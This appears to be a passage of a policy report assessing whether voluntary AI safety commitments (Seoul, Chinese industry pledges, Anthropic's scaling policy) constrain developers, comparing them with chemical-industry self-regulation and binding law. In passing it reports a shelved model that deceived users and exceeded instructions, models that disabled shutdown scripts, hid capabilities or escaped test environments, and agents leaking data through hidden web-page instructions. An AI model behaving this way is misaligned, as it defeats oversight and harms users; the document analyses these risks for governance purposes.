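The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything, because the researchers did not compare them with what the companies were doing before they signed. A company that had always red-teamed its models would get the point without changing anything. The researchers propose that each company report, six months after signing, what it has done for each commitment, which would help show what it had changed.

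The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership might have helped, since the Forum has published technical guidance intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But all six were among the seven companies that signed first, and they include the largest developers of frontier models. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, did not belong to the Forum and scored 37 percent, about the same as several companies that signed later. A single company is too little evidence to separate the effect of membership from that of size. Amazon and Meta had also belonged to the Forum for only about seven months when the scoring period ended, so much of the work that earned their points may predate their membership.

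### Who published a framework after Seoul

The main promise companies made in Seoul is easier to check because it requires them to publish a document. In the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025.

Many companies were late or fell short. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met all components of the promise. This test was stricter than checking whether a company had published anything, since a framework could appear on time and still lack a required part.

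By March 2025, 12 of the then 20 signatories had published a framework, judging by the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. More than half of the frameworks dated from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update to the international scientific review. At least seven companies therefore seem to have published between January and March, around the deadline. This is fairly good evidence that the deadline made companies publish, or at least publish sooner.

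The number then stopped rising. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted 12 in December. Companies that had missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up.

METR also recorded which frameworks contain conditions for halting a model. The Seoul promise to halt covers both development and deployment, so a framework that addresses only one is incomplete.

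| Position in December 2025, by METR's reading | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework has conditions for halting development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development only | Magic AI, Nvidia |
| Framework has neither | Cohere |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
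| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

By this count, only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with both parts of the central promise. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that METR read.

### The Chinese signatories of the Seoul text

In October 2025, critics claimed that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. They were right about the duty to publish a framework, since Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were all missing from METR's count that December of companies that had published one.

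The lapse is clearest for Zhipu, which signed in May 2024 and had about nine months to write a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only days before the deadline, which may excuse them for missing it, but not for publishing nothing in the ten months that followed.

It is less clear whether the three companies still lack frameworks in 2026. METR still lists them as having none, but its list is undated and shows the same companies without frameworks as in March 2025, so METR may not have updated it. None of the three has a widely known framework, whereas DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has published a policy with red lines.

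METR also lists no framework for the French company Mistral, so the failure is not limited to Chinese companies. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking of companies on safety.

### What the published frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that committed it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tested the 12 frameworks for this weakness. The researchers, from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, applied 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises the people responsible.

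Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor has already shown to be possible. Low scores are still unsurprising, because the standards come from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

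These scores measure what a company has written down, so a company that scores 10 percent might keep more of its promises than one that scores 30 percent. But the wording affects whether anyone can tell if a promise was kept. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. If a company has not said what makes a risk severe, critics will struggle to prove that it released a model above its threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* likewise found that companies often leave thresholds implicit in their responses, such as restricting access, instead of basing them on measurable evidence of harm.

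Most of the companies also qualify their most important promises, including promises to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure the risk from their models relative to competitors' models, which could lower standards across the industry. If one company releases a slightly riskier model, a second can release an equally risky one on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of models already available, and a third can go a little further. Each company could claim to have kept its promise while the overall risk rose.

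Stelling and colleagues noticed that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising a framework, without clearly justifying the change. Unless companies record what they changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. In the best-known revision so far, the company did give its reasons.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. In the May 2025 version, one level was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reached a level before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic was to pause.

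The original wording was slightly less blunt than this summary. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The condition was still definite enough for an outsider to say what would break it.

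Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause the scaling" or delay the deployment of models that outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) points out that this now depends on its leadership's judgement. Under the old system, someone also had to judge whether a model had reached a given level, but the policy then determined what happened next.

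Anthropic mainly cited heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument, because if the most careful developer stops, users and researchers may move to less careful ones, and the careful developer would then lose its influence over the rest of the industry.

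Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely agreed, and that some now thought AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Critics also asked why any other developer should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

Defenders and critics of the change disagree about what Anthropic had originally promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence its author wrote in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy said Anthropic employees had told them more than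 a dozen times that the policy was binding and that people should hold the company to it.

The defenders seem to be right about the text and the critics about what people reasonably believed. The timing matters more than either point in judging whether a promise constrains a developer. Anthropic withdrew the promise when, by its own account, competition had made it hard to keep. A promise to pause is only useful in those circumstances, because a company under no pressure has little reason to break it.

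Anthropic's reasoning also raises doubts about the Seoul commitments. In Seoul, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all made promises similar to Anthropic's pledge to pause. If Anthropic had expected them to keep those promises, it would have had less reason to fear pausing alone. This suggests that it did not expect much from its competitors' promises, though nobody at the company seems to have said so publicly.

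Anthropic's revision may not have breached the Seoul text, which allows companies to change their approaches as long as they explain the changes publicly, as Anthropic did. A joint text with a clause like this does little to stop a company from weakening its own rules, although it discourages the company from doing so quietly.

The argument resumed in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected to version 3.0 and to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he described as weaker, with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic commercially, including strong protections against biological misuse and the delay of its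 Mythos model.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, about two months after it dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that it did not stop holding models back. But outsiders now have less basis for predicting when it will do so again, and they must also keep track of which rules are in force. METR's *Published company policies* records four versions after 3.0, the latest being 3.4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

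### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has withheld a model even though no published promise is known to have required it to. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

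Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back, at least in the short run. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks that a model carries out without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so it still had new products to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

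OpenAI has not said which rule it applied, and the promises it had published by then do not fit the case well. The 2023 White House text has no duty to halt. The Preparedness Framework does, but METR's December 2025 survey found that it covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, while Jain's explanation concerns how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, and a model can deceive its users without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

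An internal standard was therefore probably the main reason for OpenAI's decision. The framework may also have contributed, because OpenAI might have doubted that the safeguards the framework requires would work on a model that deceived people and exceeded its instructions. OpenAI had also promised the White House that it would test its models, and without tests it might not have found the problem before release. But a developer of its size would almost certainly have tested a new model without that promise.

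Another possible explanation is that OpenAI held the agent back for ordinary commercial reasons. Businesses are unlikely to trust an agent that opens applications without permission, and a serious incident could have damaged sales of OpenAI's other models.

Whichever reason was decisive, the case suggests that competition does not always force companies to release what they have built. It is much weaker evidence that published promises work. Outsiders do not know what threshold OpenAI used, so they could not have complained that releasing the model violated it, and they might not notice if OpenAI lowered it for the next model. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and without that report the public might have learned much less.

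### What METR's review added

When it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic (2026) said it was also introducing measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The risk reports it now publishes are the main place to look for evidence of this. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its security findings. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.)

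Few readers can judge whether "low" is right, but an outside reviewer can help. On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe as of July 2026.

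They agreed, but for a different reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Good safeguards might keep the risk low as models improve, but the limit on capability will disappear within the next few models. A reader who saw only the word "low" would not know whether Anthropic was relying on its safeguards or on the models' limited capability.

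Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have produced a "low" rating whether the risk was small or large, the rating is very weak evidence of the actual risk, even if it is correct.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A study based on published documents, like the White House one, could not have found this.

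Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments did not change any of the conclusions, which is easy to believe because the conclusions were harsh. A favourable review under the same arrangement would give less assurance, since the public might not hear about a review the company had blocked.

The terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that, from 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. METR had already negotiated fuller access for a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic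 shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so.

METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but this time it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic was less confident in its low rating than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests of the risk.

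## What could make a company keep a promise published through an alliance?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause after competition made it harder to keep. It lost the trust of some outsiders, but nobody fined it. Whether a company keeps such a promise depends partly on how much it would lose by keeping it and partly on what happens to companies that break theirs.

A simple condition combines these. Let C be the cost of keeping the promise, B the direct benefit of keeping it, p the chance of being caught breaking it, and L the loss if caught. A company that considers only its own interests will keep the promise when

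C < B + p × L

B covers only what the company gains from keeping the promise, such as fewer embarrassing failures. It excludes the goodwill the company earns by signing, because the company gets that whether or not it keeps the promise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that properly red-teaming a model costs a company 10 and saves it 2 in later repairs, and that the company would lose 40 if caught skipping the tests. It will test only if 10 is less than 2 + 40p, where p is the chance of being caught, so p must exceed 20 percent. The company would therefore test if the chance were 30 percent, which makes keeping the promise worth 14, but not if it were 5 percent, which makes it worth 4.

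Generic disclosure lowers p, the chance of being caught. If a named company states that ten outside specialists attacked a particular model for three weeks in May, an employee or one of the specialists can contradict it, but nobody can do that with a pooled statement that companies use outside specialists. If moving to the pooled statement cuts the chance of being caught from 30 to 5 percent, the loss from being caught would have to exceed 160 for the company to keep its promise.

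Pooling can also lower L, the loss a company suffers if it is caught breaking the promise. If a scandal embarrasses all 18 companies that contributed to a summary, and they share the loss of 40 equally, each loses about 2.2. A company would then gain more than it lost by breaking the promise, even if it were certain to be caught.

Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI company, and companies don't decide only in this way. Some engineers will test a model because they think testing it is right. But an alliance needs the condition to hold for the members who would otherwise cut corners, and their interest in the scheme's success may not be enough. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

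### The chemical industry's experiment

Researchers have tested this reasoning on Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association made participation in the programme a condition of membership.

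Responsible Care resembled the Chinese commitments in several ways. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but a programme to use less office paper could satisfy that requirement. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which outsiders did not have to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the best-known study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

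Defenders of such programmes expected them to work without penalties because companies would shame laggards at meetings, adopt new values, and learn from one another's best practices. CAICT's collection of practices relies mainly on companies learning from one another.

King and Lenox had the kind of data that people who study AI companies lack. American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government, and King and Lenox used the reports from 3,606 facilities for 1987 to 1996. These facilities belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

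They first weighted each chemical by its danger. A substance that requires emergency action after a one-pound spill counted 5,000 times as much per pound as isopropyl alcohol, for which the threshold is 5,000 pounds. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions differed from the prediction. Finally, they compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year.

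Firms that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference in improvement disappeared in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms, although this analysis could estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the programme had made members worse, but they were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

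Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly 50 percent across the industry. The comparison with non-members casts doubt on whether Responsible Care caused members' reductions, but any member could have truthfully reported a large improvement, and a reader would probably have credited the program.

King and Lenox also explain why a common code may help the worst performers. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A shared code makes the companies look alike, creating what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". The generic entries on AIIA's website could have the same effect, intentionally or not.

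### What outside certification changed

In 2002, Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that Responsible Care cost members little and had no means of enforcement (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle). The industry replied that it was introducing a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005.

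Certification should have raised p in the condition, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. They compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

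These results show that requiring outside checks doesn't guarantee a measurable improvement. They don't prove that certification did nothing, especially for accidents, which are rare and therefore hard to study. One likely reason outside checks can fall short is that certifiers of a management system look at whether a company follows its procedures, and a company can faithfully follow poor ones. Another is that p matters only when multiplied by L, so even a certain audit won't deter a company if the worst consequence of a bad result is a request for a new plan.

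The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Since 2017, members' sulphur oxide emissions had fallen by 45 percent, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 percent, with 14 percent more facilities reporting them. Without a comparison with non-members, these emissions figures don't show what the audits achieved.

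American nuclear power is a more hopeful precedent. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who found that the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, they faced little competition, and the government's nuclear regulator backed it. The institute twice shared its assessment of a member with the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who can investigate individual companies.

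The chemical industry's experience applies only partly to AI. Its most worrying lesson applies even more strongly, because no AI developer has to publish an annual figure comparable to a factory's toxic emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. But AIIA is much closer to the state than the American chemical association was, and American competition law limited how far that association could punish its members. CAICT, which answers to a ministry and already tests models, could become something like the nuclear institute if it passed poor results to a regulator willing to act on them.

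### What levers exist in China?

AIIA could expel a company that breaks its promises, or publish its name. An expelled company might lose access to subsidies and investors. Naming companies would be easier, and AIIA could start with the four signatories that apparently disclosed nothing in 2025. AIIA is not publicly known to have done either.

CAICT runs safety tests but has not used them to enforce the commitments. In February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds tests for agents and for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. According to Concordia AI, the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas. The first results were for agents that run on users' own devices. These rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. Since CAICT usually anonymises such results, L is close to zero for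 the company with the worst score, unless CAICT privately tells a regulator or the company's customers.

Ministries can act faster and more publicly. On 5 February 2026 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of high security risks in some versions of the OpenClaw agent. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's nickname, which became a topic with more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. A warning like this about a named model would seriously hurt its developer. But the authorities were responding to a security problem in one popular product, not to a broken promise, and no ministry is known to have reprimanded a signatory for breaking the commitments.

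Government purchasing may be the strongest commercial incentive. If a company caught skipping its tests also lost a state contract, raising L from 40 to 80 in the invented example, the chance of being caught would need to exceed only 10 percent. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom buy AI as well as develop it, so they could ask suppliers for named evidence of red-teaming. No public tender or purchasing rule is known to require a supplier to keep the AIIA commitments.

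Chinese institutions have done more to turn commitments into standards than to develop any other way of making companies keep them. In September 2026, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a separate body, described a process in which industry bodies collect cases of good practice, share information about incidents, and bring users and security companies together to write group standards, some of which may become industry or national standards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

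Most Chinese standards are voluntary, but a regulator can make one binding in practice by using it to decide which products to approve. A regulator has already done this with a technical document on generative AI that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. Companies that want to register a chatbot must now test the chatbot against questions based on that document. However, the document came from a standards body, not from companies' promises.

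### What Chinese law already requires

Kwan Yee Ng's *AI Policy in China* divides Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. A company that signs the commitments faces all of these layers at once, so it may keep its promise only because the law requires it.

The most demanding of the binding rules on AI requires developers to register public chatbots and image generators. According to Concordia AI, the developer first carries out a safety assessment, which includes the test questions, and then gives regulators access to the model before release so they can check its performance. Both the provincial and national internet regulators must approve. If either refuses, the company cannot lawfully launch the product, which is a far greater loss than anything in the commitments.

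Three successive Chinese regulations required developers to file information with the same algorithm registry and pass a security self-assessment (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Regulators could reuse these tools each time and gained experience as they did.

Several older laws also cover AI companies. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law among those in force. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to name someone responsible for security and to prepare an incident plan. An October 2025 revision added an article on AI but created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

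An April 2026 rule from the industry ministry and nine other institutions goes further by requiring companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. High-risk projects also need a review by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the final version dropped this phrase. CAICT plans to help write the supporting standards and may set up a centre to carry out reviews for other institutions.

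The table compares these rules with the 2024 Commitments.

| Commitment | Binding rules on the same subject | What the promise adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and risk management | A person responsible for cybersecurity; an AI ethics committee | Risk baselines; measures for open-source releases |
| Testing before release | Safety assessment and regulators' checks for public generative services | Red-teaming of every model and update, including those outside registration |
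| Data | Laws on data security and personal information; a duty to improve the quality of training data | Little, except explicit attention to data poisoning and trade secrets |
| Infrastructure | Cybersecurity duties, including an incident plan | Regular penetration tests of AI systems |
| Transparency | Providers must publish whom their service suits and what it is for | Disclosure of safety measures and limitations |
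| Frontier research | No general duty | Nearly everything |

The data and infrastructure clauses mostly repeat the law, so companies have good reason to keep them, but the penalties for breaking them come from the law and not the alliance. The promises on open-source releases and frontier research go well beyond the binding rules, and a company that neglected them would face few consequences.

This also makes the evidence about individual companies harder to interpret. For example, DeepSeek's new policy requires an internal ethics committee to approve some releases. That policy may result more from the April rule than from any promise DeepSeek made through AIIA.

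### The standards and guidance of 2026

China has also issued much guidance that falls between promise and law. On 14 September 2026, TC260 released the third version of its general guidance on AI risks, written under the direction of the national internet regulator with help from research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers many of the same problems as the commitments, including data poisoning, leaks and weak infrastructure. It describes loss of control in more detail than either AIIA text, mentioning models that have disabled a shutdown script, hidden their capabilities during tests, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. It warns that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models and that developers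 cannot repair every copy. The 2024 Commitments refer to this problem only with the words "appropriate safety measures".

The document is not law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said on state television that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and that companies which followed it would gain credibility with consumers, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that expects its regulator to use the document this way faces a higher L than the word "voluntary" suggests, though how much higher depends on the regulator.

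The guidance could raise p as well. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the guidance, described a combination of self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. AIIA's scheme has so far had only the self-assessment. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, acknowledged that regular professional testing for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards still needed to be developed. Together, the two statements, both reported by 央广网, suggest that the planned checks can't yet be carried out in full.

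Standards would make the guidance more definite. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) described the previous version of the AI Safety Governance Framework as a roadmap for standards. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* connected the framework's five risk levels with a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications, which TC260 was inviting experts to help develop.

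In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, with Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT among the vice-chairs. Its priorities for the year include agents, safeguards, data protection and assessing the maturity of companies' safety capabilities. These assessments could eventually be used to measure the safety teams that companies promised in the commitments. A separate TC260 report proposes eight new standards for agents, six of them for the next one or two years.

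Signatories help write some of this guidance. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft TC260's *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, which calls for human control and emergency intervention at key stages. Their knowledge probably makes the guidelines more practical, but drafting them also gives the companies a chance to keep out requirements they would find expensive.

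### Laws that give force to published statements elsewhere

Outside China, a company's voluntary public statements can create legal risks. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order, which arose from allegedly deceptive privacy promises. An AI company that falsely told customers it red-teamed every model could face a case on the same principle.

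This approach works best against specific claims about the present. A regulator would struggle to prove that "we take safety seriously" was false, and a company is usually allowed to change plans it announced sincerely.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is a small sum for these companies, since the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a finding by the state's attorney general would also be bad publicity.

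A law that penalizes a company for departing from its own framework can discourage ambitious promises, because it gives the company a reason to write a modest framework. This may help explain why Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" seemed weak to Nathan Calvin.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 but takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeated violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million.

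Neither state gives its officials the routine pre-release access to models that Chinese regulators have. Singer makes a similar point in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* about how the law's testing requirements differ for OpenAI and Alibaba. American companies may disclose more about catastrophic risks, while Chinese companies face more official checks on the content of their public services.

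The European Union combines a voluntary code of practice with binding law. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce severe risks. The code, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show that they comply in another way. Signatories of the code's safety chapter must define levels of risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office.

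On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law also applies to Chinese developers that supply their models in the EU. Of the arrangements described here, this one comes closest, at least on paper, to King and Lenox's informed outsiders, because the Commission can both investigate and punish a company.

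### A first step towards rules, or a way to put them off?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to binding rules that followed them. California's law made it a duty to publish a safety framework, which several developers had already promised to do in Seoul. AIIA's self-discipline pledge preceded Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, though it may not have caused them. Promises let companies and officials find out what is practical before a mistake becomes law. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers some support too. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, accepted for the sake of argument that the programme began as an attempt to head off "an avalanche of regulation", but described its later growth into one with mandatory audits as remarkable.

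The same history supports the critics. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, observed that American trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. These industries have the most reason to fear regulation. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care five years after it started and called for a different regulatory approach, but the association did not require outside certification for another eleven years.

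The threat of regulation can strengthen voluntary schemes, and Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that agencies in Japan and Europe use such threats to get companies to join. The threat encourages companies to keep their promises only if officials distinguish between those that do and those that merely sign. Otherwise, every signatory benefits from the delay in regulation, while only those that keep their promises bear the burden of doing so.

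In China the evidence is mixed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that, after its rules on generative AI, the internet regulator kept its influence through TC260's yearly guidance rather than rushing to issue more binding law. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Three groups of legal scholars have written their own proposals, while two state media articles in April 2026 argued that a comprehensive law would be premature or too rigid.

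That same month, however, the government issued binding rules on ethics committees and AI companions. The commitments haven't stopped it from regulating, and its wish to promote the industry is an obvious explanation for its caution about a general law. If officials wanted to turn the commitments into law, they could use the clauses on testing and security, but they would have to write any rule on withholding a dangerous model themselves.

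## Have the Chinese signatories changed what they do?

The Chinese commitments constrain a signatory only if it acts differently because of them. Signs of this could include a delayed release, a dangerous capability left out of a model, a published test result or a new safety team. A company might do any of these for other reasons, so there must also be evidence linking the action to the commitments. For example, the company might cite them as its reason or act just before a CAICT deadline. It might also do something that the commitments require and the law does not, while similar companies that never signed do not change their behavior.

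No signatory appears to have said publicly that the commitments led it to delay or change a model. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from outsiders who grade the companies or test their models.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers six Western developers and three signatories: Alibaba's cloud business, DeepSeek, and Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad). The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

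Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The table compares the Chinese companies with Anthropic and the three weakest Western companies. "Existential safety" refers to a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Area | Anthropic | Meta | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
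| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Overall grade | C+ | D+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |
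| Overall grade in December 2025 | C+ | D | D | D- | D | D | Not graded |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, almost the same as Meta, xAI and Mistral, which average 0.77. The wide gap is between the three leading American developers and everyone else, so nationality explains less of the ranking than it first appears to.

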